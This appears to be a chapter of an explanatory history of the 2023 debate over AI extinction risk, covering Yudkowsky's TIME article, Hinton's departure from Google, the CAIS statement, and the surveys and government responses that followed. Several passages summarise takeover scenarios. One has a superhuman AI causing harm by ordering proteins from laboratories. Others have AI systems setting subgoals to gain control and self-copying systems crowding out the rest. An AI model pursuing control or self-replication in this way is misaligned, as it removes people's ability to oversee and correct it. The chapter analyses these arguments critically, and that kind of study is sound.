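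Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the organisers also cited, had a different objection. In her research, she argued that AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions, even without reaching human-level intelligence. A critic could therefore share the organisers' concern about human survival but disagree with them about where the danger lay.

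### Yudkowsky's answer in TIME

Yudkowsky refused to sign for the opposite reason. In TIME on 29 March he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the organisers had understated the danger and asked for too little. While they had written about "human-competitive" AI, he was concerned with what happens after AI becomes smarter than people, and he thought a laboratory might reach that point without noticing.

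His central claim was that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He gave the familiar reason that developers do not know how to make such a system care about people. He argued that it could do harm without a robot body, by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that already make proteins to order. He compared humanity's chances in a conflict with it to those of a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs.

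He also thought a six-month pause would be useless because AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its present state, and making superhuman systems safe could easily take at least half as long. Researchers would be unable to learn from a serious failure, as engineers normally do, because in his scenario the first one would kill everyone.

| | Pause letter | Yudkowsky's article |
|---|---|---|
| Length of halt | At least six months | Indefinite |
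| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs, with a cap on computing power that falls over time |
| Enforcement | Government moratorium if companies do not agree | International agreements, tracking of all GPUs sold (the chips used for training), and airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary |
| Main fear | Several, including propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control | The death of everyone on Earth |

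Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes caused the most controversy. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre in a country outside the agreement he proposed, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In notes added on 30 and 31 March, he replied that he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He meant that a threat of nuclear retaliation should not deter governments from a conventional strike. He also wrote that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan and that he expected everyone to die.

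This was a large change from 2010, when Yudkowsky and his colleagues had doubted that anyone could enforce a restrictive treaty. By 2023 he thought the better options were gone. Friends gave him a little hope by telling him that when people outside the industry first heard of the risk, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build the thing. He found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years. He wrote the article for those people, and included an email from his partner about a child's first lost tooth, which he connected with the fear that the child would not live to grow up.

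Yudkowsky was making the same case at much greater length on podcasts. In February he had appeared on *Bankless*, a cryptocurrency show, in an episode called "We're All Gonna Die". Lex Fridman, who interviews scientists and technologists, released a conversation with him of more than three hours on 30 March, and Dwarkesh Patel released one of about four hours in early April. Tegmark also went on Fridman's show that spring. He blamed the race between AI companies on "Moloch", a monster from an Allen Ginsberg poem whose name he used for the competitive pressure that drives everyone towards an outcome nobody chose. Unlike a press briefing, a podcast gives a guest time to go through an argument and a host time to object to it.

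### From a forum to the White House

Yudkowsky had spent years setting out his reasoning on LessWrong, the internet forum he founded. In June 2022 he published a long post there listing about forty reasons to expect disaster, written for readers who already knew the debate. Readers of the *TIME* article didn't need that background. The article's claim reached the White House a day after the magazine published it.

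At the White House press briefing on 30 March, a reporter told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would, according to The American Presidency Project's transcript. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published the previous October. When the reporter then quoted an expert who believed that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good, people in the room laughed.

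He asked, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre did not answer the question. During the exchange, she referred to a "comprehensive process" five times and thanked him for the drama.

Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified the reporter as its correspondent Peter Doocy and the expert as Yudkowsky. Doocy began with the letter, which a thousand respectable people had signed, and then turned to the article for a more memorable sentence.

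Doocy's question left out much of Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky's prediction was about superhumanly smart AI built under present conditions, but in Doocy's version the lack of a pause was enough to kill everyone. Doocy also asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, although Yudkowsky had written that the danger does not depend on whether AI is conscious. Jean-Pierre answered the question about extinction by pointing to the blueprint, which is mostly about present harms. Its five principles deal with matters such as discrimination, privacy and the option of dealing with a human being.

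The article on the Fox website included some of what the exchange had left out, such as Yudkowsky's condition about superhuman AI. Other outlets reported the exchange itself. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) appeared in the *Independent* two days after it, with both the laugh and the prediction of universal death in the headline. The episode shows that a reporter could put the claim to the White House in March 2023. It is weaker evidence that people there could take the claim seriously in public, since the press secretary neither endorsed nor rejected it, and the joke gave everyone an easy way to avoid discussing it.

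### An experiment with seven news items

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch group that had placed the two op-eds, tested whether items like these changed people's minds. It ran seven surveys of 50 American adults each, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each group read or watched one item. Before and after, participants ranked three events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the chance that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The Observatory counted a participant's awareness as raised if they added AI to their list or moved it up, a rule from an earlier experiment described in its *Paper Summary*.

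| Item | Awareness raised | Rise in mean extinction estimate | Rise in mean concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist*, on stopping AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| *TIME*, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *TIME*, Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
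| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

Otto Barten runs the Observatory and co-wrote the second *TIME* article, which produced one of the two smallest rises in the extinction estimate. That is some reassurance that the researchers did not bias the test in their own favour. The Fox video has the same title as the network's report on the White House briefing, so participants in that group very probably watched Doocy's exchange with Jean-Pierre. If so, the experiment tested Yudkowsky's claim both in his own words and as a joke at the briefing.

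The Observatory concluded that items from trusted outlets work better, but groups of 50 are too small to support most of the ranking. *The Economist*'s 52 percent and Yudkowsky's 48 percent differ by two people, 26 against 24. For a share near one half, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50), or about 14 percentage points, which gives a range of 38 to 66 percent for *The Economist* and 34 to 62 percent for Yudkowsky.

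The margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 19 points, because both figures are uncertain. Yudkowsky's 18-point lead over a Fox item falls just short of that. *The Economist*'s 22-point lead just exceeds it, but seven items make 21 pairs, and about one of those would exceed the margin by chance even if all the items worked equally well.

The difference is clearer when groups are combined. The four items at the top of the table raised awareness in 49 percent of 200 people, and the two Fox items did so in about 30 percent of 100. The gap is 19 points, with a margin of error of about 11, so the Fox items probably had less effect on these participants. This comparison somewhat favors finding a difference, because the items were sorted into strong and weak after the results were known.

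Trust is one possible reason. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *TIME*, compared with 55 and 62 percent in the two Fox groups. But a reader of the study pointed out that people on Prolific are unusually educated and liberal, and that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A sample of regular Fox viewers might have produced the opposite ranking. The items also differed in content. In the CNN interview an AI researcher explained the danger, while in another item a press secretary laughed at it.

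A few people can also greatly change the average extinction estimate. If 5 people in a group of 50 raise their estimate from 10 to 90 percent and the other 45 do not change theirs, the mean rises by 8 points. The Observatory suspected that this had happened to some extent in the CNN and Fox groups, where the medians moved much less than the means. Yudkowsky's 11-point rise is the largest in the table, but it is hard to distinguish from the 9 points for CNN and CNBC. If individual changes typically varied by around 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 8 points.

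The study had no control group, and a larger sample would not fix that. Suppose another 50 people had read about supervolcanoes and then ranked the causes of extinction again. Many would probably have added volcanoes because the topic was fresh in their minds. Some of the rise in awareness of AI must be the same effect. Participants could also guess which answer interested the researchers, since they answered the same questions before and after reading an article about AI killing everyone. A control group that read something unrelated would have shown how much answers change when people answer twice. That change matters because the Observatory counted people whose awareness rose without subtracting any whose awareness fell.

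Participants gave their second set of answers in the same sitting, a few minutes after reading, when an effect should be close to its strongest. The Observatory acknowledges that it measured only short-term effects.

In a second report on the experiment, the Existential Risk Observatory found that 24 percent of participants initially wanted laboratories to stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. Afterwards, support averaged 39 percent. It was highest, at 54 percent, among people who had seen the CNN and CNBC interviews, both of which argued for a pause, and it fell only among people who had seen Fox material. These figures have the same weaknesses as the others, but they suggest that some people who hear a warning will support a policy when somebody explains how the two are connected.

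The experiment also cannot show how much the *TIME* article affected the public. Participants were paid to read it, whereas a subscriber could stop at the headline. The size of an audience can also easily matter more than the share of it that an item affects. To use invented numbers, if 100,000 people finish the article and it raises awareness in 48 percent of them, it affects 48,000. If a million people watch the television clip of Doocy's joke based on the article to the end, and it raises awareness in only 30 percent of them, it affects 300,000, about six times as many.

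## May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and the extinction statement

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and wanted to talk about the dangers of AI. Hinton, who was 75, had worked for half a century on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto built one that learned to recognise flowers, dogs and cars in photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million. OpenAI later used the same general approach to build ChatGPT. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

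Hinton had not signed the pause letter, because he did not want to criticise Google or its competitors in public while he still worked at Google.

### What Hinton said when he left

Hinton spent much of the interview on subjects other than extinction. Fortune reported the same day that he found it "hard to see how you can prevent the bad actors" from misusing AI. He also worried that companies were starting to let AI systems run code that the systems had written themselves. He used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but he no longer did.

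On Twitter that day, Hinton objected to many readers' interpretation of his resignation as a protest against Google. He wrote that the company had acted very responsibly and that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google. The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), based on a conversation at his London home just after the news broke, gives more reasons. He found technical work harder at 75, he thought his praise of Google would be more credible once he had left, and he believed that people who work for an organisation censor themselves even if nobody tells them to.

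Hinton also expressed less regret than the headlines suggested. He told the *Times* that a part of him regretted his life's work, but he told *The Spectator* that he didn't really have regrets, because the work had been a wise choice at the time. In October he again said he had none, according to U of T News' *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* (2023).

### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton told *The Spectator* that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better than the programs that imitated them. After PaLM, a Google language model, explained to him why a joke was funny, he concluded that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence.

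He had two arguments for this, one of them based on size. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports his figures of about 100 trillion connections in a human brain and between half a trillion and a trillion in the technology behind ChatGPT. Yet Hinton reckoned that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. With at most a hundredth of the connections and at least a hundred times the knowledge, the program would be storing some 10,000 times as much per connection. Hinton suggested that it might have a much better way of learning than people do.

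That conclusion is shaky because GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which could explain much of its knowledge even if it had no better way of learning than the brain. The brain also uses its connections to see, walk and keep a body alive, none of which counts as knowledge in the comparison. Hinton answered the complaint that neural networks need enormous amounts of data by saying that a system like GPT-4, once trained, can learn new things very quickly.

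His other argument, about copying, is stronger. A company can run thousands of identical copies of a program, let each learn from different data, and then combine what they have learned by sharing the changes in their connection strengths. People share knowledge more slowly because they have to put it into words. Hinton compared such a system to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients, including dozens with a condition that most doctors never see. This advantage comes from digital hardware and doesn't depend on how clever any one copy is. But it shows only that such systems could learn faster than people, so Hinton still needed a separate reason to think they would do harm.

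Hinton used an argument that Bostrom and Russell had made years before. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports a talk from two days after the *Times* article, in which Hinton predicted that somebody would give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals. He expected the systems to soon find that more control helps with almost any other goal. He told *The Spectator* that a baby in a highchair learns the same thing by dropping a spoon and watching its mother pick it up.

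Hinton also argued from evolution that if several highly capable systems existed and one began to copy itself, the best copier would crowd out the rest, and being nice to people would not obviously help it win. Bostrom's paperclip maker is dangerous because its designers chose a bad goal, but in Hinton's version the outcome could be bad even if most designers chose well, because the few systems that spread most aggressively would take over. He didn't explain how a system would get access to enough computers to start copying itself, or why its owners would fail to notice.

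Hinton shared much of Yudkowsky's fear but had no solution to offer. He thought there was no chance of a pause, because China would carry on if Western laboratories stopped.

### A founder's word

Nobody could tell the public that Hinton didn't understand the technology, as a computer scientist could in 2014 about Hawking, a physicist, and Musk, a businessman. Joshua Rothman, who profiled Hinton for the *New Yorker*, said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that he had kept working on neural networks when nobody thought they would succeed, and had turned out to be right. Hinton was also a convert who told *The Spectator* that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", so critics could not easily count him among the small circle of people who had been warning about it for two decades.

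These are better reasons to listen to Hinton than to agree with him. Being good at building a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects, and Hinton's record of predictions is mixed. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but seven years later hospitals were still hiring them. LeCun, who won the same prize for the same body of work, thought the fear of extinction was ridiculous, so Hinton's prize isn't enough to show that he is right.

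Hinton's resignation may have done as much as his reputation to draw attention to his warnings. CBS had already published an interview on 25 March in which he said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. In May he said more, and his resignation also gave reporters an event to write about. Within days the White House, Senator Bernie Sanders and Elon Musk had contacted him to discuss the risks, according to The Decoder (2023).

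The news spread well beyond politics. On the American radio network NPR, Allyn (2023) played a recording of the rapper Snoop Dogg at a conference in Beverly Hills that month. Snoop Dogg had heard that "the old dude that created AI" thought it wasn't safe because the AIs had their own minds, and he wondered whether he was in a movie. The recording is strong evidence of how far the news reached, but it also shows how much of an argument can be lost as it spreads. Hinton's points about copying, subgoals and control had been reduced to the idea that machines have minds of their own.

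### Probabilities that came later

When Hinton left Google, he didn't give the 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction that many people now associate with him. When the *Spectator* interviewer pressed him for a number, he first refused, then said that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on should say 50 percent, which he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal.

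Hinton's 50 percent was a way of saying that he did not know. Giving every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favor one is what philosophers call the principle of indifference, and the result depends on how a person lists the possibilities. If the list is that AI kills everyone or does not, extinction gets a half. If the list is that AI kills everyone, takes over but leaves people alive, or stays under control, extinction gets a third, even though nothing about the world has changed.

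Hinton's lower figures came later. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, dates his figure of about 10 percent to later in 2023. When the BBC asked him in December 2024 whether his view had changed, he replied "Not really, 10% to 20%", this time for the next 30 years. NDTV reported this as an increase. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he called 10 percent a reasonable guess in September 2026 but said nobody knew how to make a proper estimate.

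Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, complained that same month that the number wasn't based on science or research. Hinton replied in October, according to the first of the two Chinese articles, that he wasn't predicting anything but wanted people to understand that something very serious could really happen. He compared it to a car with a 10 percent chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. Huang is right that the number wasn't calculated, but Hinton's defence doesn't depend on a calculation. Someone can have good grounds for thinking a risk is too high to ignore without being able to work it out precisely.

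### Twenty-two words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..."

David Krueger, an AI researcher at Cambridge, had suggested using a single sentence for the statement. In April he had complained in *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) about the laughter at the White House briefing and asked why so many AI researchers still played down the danger. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that a short statement allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about the exact risks or what to do. He didn't want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message.

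Hendrycks was just as deliberate about the word "extinction". In *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, Heaven quotes him comparing "existential risk" to a Rorschach test, in which people see different things in the same inkblot. A reader might take the phrase to mean an economic crash, whereas "extinction" has only one meaning. Hendrycks chose it even though many of the people involved were also concerned about other risks.

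Unlike the pause letter, which had listed many worries and made one specific demand, the extinction statement named one worry and made no specific demand. People who wanted government licences for AI companies, a total ban, or only more research money could all sign it. This made the agreement broad, but it also meant that signers did not have to change anything about their work.

Kevin Roose, the columnist to whom the Bing chatbot had declared its love, announced the statement in the *New York Times* in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The centre had first shown the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the major laboratories, where employees added their names. By launch day it had more than 350 signatures, including those of Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis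 of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Few people from such companies had signed the pause letter.

Some signers worked outside AI. Those who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also include Bill Gates, the climate writer Bill McKibben, a former UN disarmament chief and several Chinese academics. Some well-known researchers did not sign. LeCun had not signed by launch day and soon called the talk of doom "preposterously ridiculous". Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's main AI research team, replied in *Existential Risk?* that he respected some of the scientists who had signed but wanted a conversation about realistic risks.

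CNN, Fox News, Bloomberg and the BBC covered the statement. *TIME* put "The End of Humanity" on the cover of its 12 June issue.

### Common knowledge

The organisers wrote on the signature page that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously.

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten researchers who share an office are all privately worried about extinction. Each would speak up if at least three colleagues felt the same way, but each believes that only one does, so nobody says anything, and the silence reinforces that belief. Sending each of them the results of an anonymous survey would help a little, but no one could be sure that the others had read them. If six of them then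 sign a public statement, everyone in the office can see the names and knows that the others can too. All ten are now willing to speak, even though none of them has become more worried about AI.

Hendrycks described the problem in much the same way. He told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and he called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. The list of signatories is the best evidence for this account, since three chief executives signed a sentence that would have sounded eccentric a year earlier. But, like the pause letter's list, it leaves out everyone who declined to sign, so it can't show how common the private worry was.

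The general public does not seem to have made the same mistake. If anything, Americans overestimated how worried others were. In April the think tank Rethink Priorities asked American adults what share of the population thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18 percent and the median 13 percent, but only 9 percent thought so themselves when asked directly. The pollsters pointed out that some respondents may have hidden their own fear to avoid sounding unhinged, but the gap could equally exist because people are bad at guessing percentages.

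### Hype, self-interest and money

Critics asked why people who believed their product might kill everyone were still building it. Warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker thought it distracted regulators from biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and the energy that AI consumes. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the executives were essentially saying "hold me back!", which he called a form of bluffing.

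A more specific charge concerns regulation. Altman had publicly supported government licences for the makers of the most advanced models. If a licence cost a hypothetical $10 million, a company that spends a billion dollars a year would hardly notice, but a start-up with $5 million would have to close. Large companies can therefore gain from strict rules even if they dislike them.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In 1953 cigarette executives responded to evidence against smoking by calling for more research. AI companies, Kayser-Bril argues, flood the debate with possible future risks. But the tobacco companies denied that their product killed people, while AI executives volunteered that theirs might. For the comparison to hold, talk of extinction would have to lead governments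 to regulate future systems and leave present ones alone. That is possible, but the companies' motives can't establish what governments did.

The charge of self-interest also fits some signers much better than others. Hinton had just left Google, and Bengio was a professor. Some people in the industry also didn't find the message useful. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called the subject "an absurd use of our time", and LeCun, another critic, worked for Meta. Even Rushkoff wrote "They mean well. Most of them" in an email to *Popular Science*.

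Hendrycks answered the complaint that extinction warnings distract from present harms by saying that it would be reckless to ignore those harms and equally reckless to attend only to them. The principle is hard to fault, but it doesn't help a minister with one bill and limited parliamentary time decide what to address first.

Other critics disputed the warning itself, not the signers' motives. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, saw no more evidence for it than there had been in 1950 and told Heaven that "ghost stories are contagious". Researchers writing in Noema considered extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, because such a system would face physical limits and people would have many chances to intervene. They allowed that the discussion might draw attention to safety.

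In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt reported that organisations linked to effective altruism had given half a billion dollars since 2014 to work on existential risk from AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. By her figures, Open Philanthropy also supplied over 90 percent of the Center for AI Safety's funding. She described the result as a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that had taken over media coverage and regulation.

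The funding mattered, because without it there might have been no organisation to draft the statement, collect the signatures and take them to a newspaper. But half a billion dollars over about nine years is about $55 million a year, and it paid for technical research as well as advocacy, so it was far from a publicity budget. Weiss-Blatt's funding argument also doesn't explain the warnings from Hinton, who did not need a grant. A reader objected under the article that the people at the centre of the campaign had been making the same case for more than a decade, in low-paying jobs. Foundations also fund much of the work on AI's present harms, including the institute where Baker worked.

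Weiss-Blatt quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objected that the half a billion dollars could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria, or one life for every $5,000. This is a serious objection for a movement that judges charities this way, but its strength depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether the money makes it less likely, which the two sides dispute.

### Governments respond

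Officials had begun to take an interest before the statement came out. In early May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris. On 16 May, Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee.

The subject of extinction almost didn't come up at the hearing, though the hearing is often remembered as the moment when the warning reached Congress. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs in reply, and another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had to point out that he had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said that he feared causing significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".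 Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement that used the word "extinction".

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* welcomed his reaction and claimed that attitudes at the White House had changed rapidly too. The press secretary had laughed in March, but the administration's plan for AI research now called for work on the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence".

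The change was real, but smaller than the newsletter suggests. The administration published the research plan on 23 May, a week before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have caused it. Officials must also have drafted much of the plan before Hinton resigned. The plan is about which research to fund. When reporters asked Karine Jean-Pierre about the extinction statement, she didn't laugh, but she didn't endorse it. She said that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that the country had to mitigate its risks before it could seize the opportunities.

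The extinction statement was a single sentence, which made it easy to quote in speeches. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in full in September. Sunak did the same in October, a few days before his government's summit, though he added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk.

On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that required companies training the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the US government. On 1 and 2 November officials from 28 countries, including the United States and China, met company executives and researchers at Bletchley Park in England. The countries' joint declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. It did not commit anyone to a pause, licensing or a limit on computing power.

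The governments also disagreed about which dangers to worry about. In a speech in London on the first day of the summit, Harris made the critics' point about present harms using the campaigners' word "existential". She argued that an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat.

### What Americans thought in April and June

Rethink Priorities polled American adults in April, before Hinton's resignation (2,444 respondents), and again on 2 and 3 June, just after the extinction statement (2,407 respondents). It recruited both samples through Prolific, the website that the Existential Risk Observatory had also used. To correct for who takes surveys there, it estimated how answers varied with age, education, party and other characteristics, then weighted the estimates to match the adult population.

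In June, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated that 59 percent of US adults agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. When Elsey and Moss asked about support instead of agreement, the estimates were 58 percent in favour and 22 percent against.

The 59 percent agreement does not show that most people expect disaster. Agreeing with a sentence on a screen takes little effort, and people can consistently think that AI is an unlikely cause of extinction and that governments should still make the risk a priority. In April, only 4 percent picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, fewer than picked any of the other four specific causes on the list, while 42 percent picked nuclear war.

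The word "alongside" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, or only that it belongs somewhere on the same list. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the pollsters asked a new sample for their reasons. Among those who disagreed, 36 percent said that other problems mattered more, often climate change, and many objected specifically to the comparison with war or pandemics. Another 23 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent thought it was not a threat yet. One person had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and was still waiting 39 years later. (The press release, Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), puts the "not yet" group at 7.9 percent. In the full report that is the share who gave this reason together with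 other priorities.)

Worry about AI changed little between the two polls. In April, 71 percent of adults said they worried a little or not at all in daily life about its negative effects, compared with 68 percent in June.

Elsey and Moss also compared the whole range of answers by imagining that someone picks one adult at random from each month. They put the chance that the June adult is the more worried at 52 percent, where 50 would mean no difference. That figure counts each tie as half. The published shares make it possible to reconstruct roughly how it comes about:

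| Worry in daily life | April | June |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% |
| Only a little | 44% | 44% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% |
| A lot or more | 8% | 8% |

With these shares, the June adult is more worried in about 36 percent of pairs, the April adult is more worried in 32 percent, and they are equally worried in 32 percent. Counting half of the ties toward the June adult raises 36 percent to 52 percent. The change from April to June is within the pollsters' margin of error, so there may have been no change.

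Americans were about as worried about AI in their daily lives after May as before, even though a founder of the field had resigned and the heads of three AI companies had warned of extinction that month. People may still have taken in the warnings. The question covered every bad effect of AI, and people seldom spend their days worrying about things they can't change. The June poll also began only three days after the statement appeared, and many respondents may have first learned of it from the survey.

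The June poll asked respondents for the percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26 percent, the median was 15 percent and the most common answer was about 1 percent. A single set of answers can produce all three figures. For example, if ten people answered 0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 25, 50, 60 and 90, the mean would be 26, the median 15 and the most common answer 1.

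Americans put the risk at 26 percent on average, but their most common answer was 1 percent, so campaigners and sceptics could each cite an accurate figure that suited their case. The median is the safest single figure because a few very high answers barely affect it, but it doesn't show how divided people were. About 13 percent saw no chance at all. Some of those who said 50 percent probably meant that they had no idea, which is what Hinton had meant when he gave that figure in *The Spectator*.

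These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the April poll, in which, as Elsey and Moss recall, 66 percent thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". The April questions covered the next 10 years and the next 50, while the June question ran to 2100, 77 years away. The June report doesn't specify which April question produced the 66 percent. Within the April poll alone, the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely rose from 9 percent to 22 percent when the period grew from 10 years to 50. The apparent drop in disbelief over the seven weeks between the polls may therefore partly reflect the longer period.

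The answer format also changed, from a choice of phrases to a number. Someone who thought the chance was 1 percent in both months could have ticked "not at all likely" in April and typed 1 in June.

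## How researchers who had warned for years reacted

Long-standing advocates discussed the events of 2023 mainly with one another, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Their posts are useful because the writers did not yet know how things would turn out. But most people who write there already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they discuss sceptics such as LeCun mainly to answer them. Campaigners on present harms are mostly absent. One such group, the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, objects that a focus on superintelligence draws attention away from democratic governance and environmental limits. Forum users also followed mostly English-language media. Geoffrey Miller, an American psychologist, had to ask other readers whether anything similar was happening in China.

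### Relief, impatience and dismay

Some people who feared that AI might overpower humanity kept quiet because they thought they would sound weird. On 23 March 2023, five days before the pause letter became public, Akash (2023) tried to reassure them in *The Overton Window widens* by listing well-known people and outlets that had discussed the danger. For example, Ezra Klein had asked readers of the *New York Times* whether they would work on a technology they thought had a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity. *TIME* and Vox had run articles on the risk, and the heads of AI companies had spoken about it openly.

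Akash compiled the examples in *The Overton Window widens* by searching for about an hour and asking friends. Anyone who looks for examples this way will find some, and the list doesn't show how many journalists ignored the subject or mocked it. A week after the post, people laughed at Peter Doocy's question in the White House briefing room. Some of the entries are also weaker than they look. The Hawking interview dates from 2014, as Akash acknowledged, and Bill Gates had written that the problem of AI running out of control was "no more urgent today" than a few months earlier.

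Researchers who had warned for years had more reason to feel relieved by the end of May. In *AI #14*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that "no one laughed" when the extinction statement came up at the White House.

One forum reader of Akash's post did not welcome the attention. This reader had liked AI safety when it meant research on making systems reliable, but thought it had become a movement about fear and opposition to progress. Now that influential people were listening, the reader worried that the movement might succeed and governments might ban open-source models.

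Otto Barten, who had given up a job in the energy transition to found the Existential Risk Observatory, replied to Akash within seven hours. He was delighted that the message was spreading but wrote that "it doesn't nearly go fast enough". Hawking, Bostrom and Musk had been speaking out for close to a decade without changing what most people thought. In a later comment, Barten complained that there was basically one paper on how a government could enforce a pause, possibly because everyone else had thought the idea too far outside the Overton window to be worth studying. A minister who came to support a pause in April 2023 would therefore have had very little research to base a bill on.

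Miller thought it ironic that anyone needed to introduce the public to the idea, since people had already watched it in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. He suspected that journalists who dismiss science fiction will still listen to billionaires and top scientists. The coverage of Hawking and Musk fits that suspicion, though the films may equally have made the warning harder to believe by leading audiences to associate it with killer robots.

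Wei Dai, who had written on LessWrong for many years, was dismayed by the celebrations over the extinction statement. In the forum thread *Statement on AI Extinction*, he asked whether it was "nuts" that a statement so obvious could ever have been outside the Overton window. He reasoned that if experts had left something this simple unsaid, they might also be leaving out other truths people would need to build a superintelligence safely. One possible example he gave was that wrong answers to philosophical questions could lead to serious, irreversible mistakes.

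His inference is reasonable if the statement was obvious and people avoided making it for fear of looking foolish. But many of those who had not made it did not believe it. Meredith Whittaker of Signal, for example, called such warnings ghost stories.

Another reader in the thread was frustrated that the organisers had stopped adding names at least a day before the launch. The reader found Hinton's signature impressive, but argued that academics who had kept their worries private would have found it more useful to know who at their own university had signed, because they could work with those people. The objection is a good one, because the statement was meant to create common knowledge.

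A later commenter in the thread called the statement the most important one on AI risk to date. The commenter thought that ChatGPT had made it acceptable to say that AI could be very capable, and that the statement had done the same for saying that AI could cause extinction. In nearly every talk to officials and business leaders, the commenter showed a slide with the statement's text and some of the signatures.

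### "Too successful too soon"

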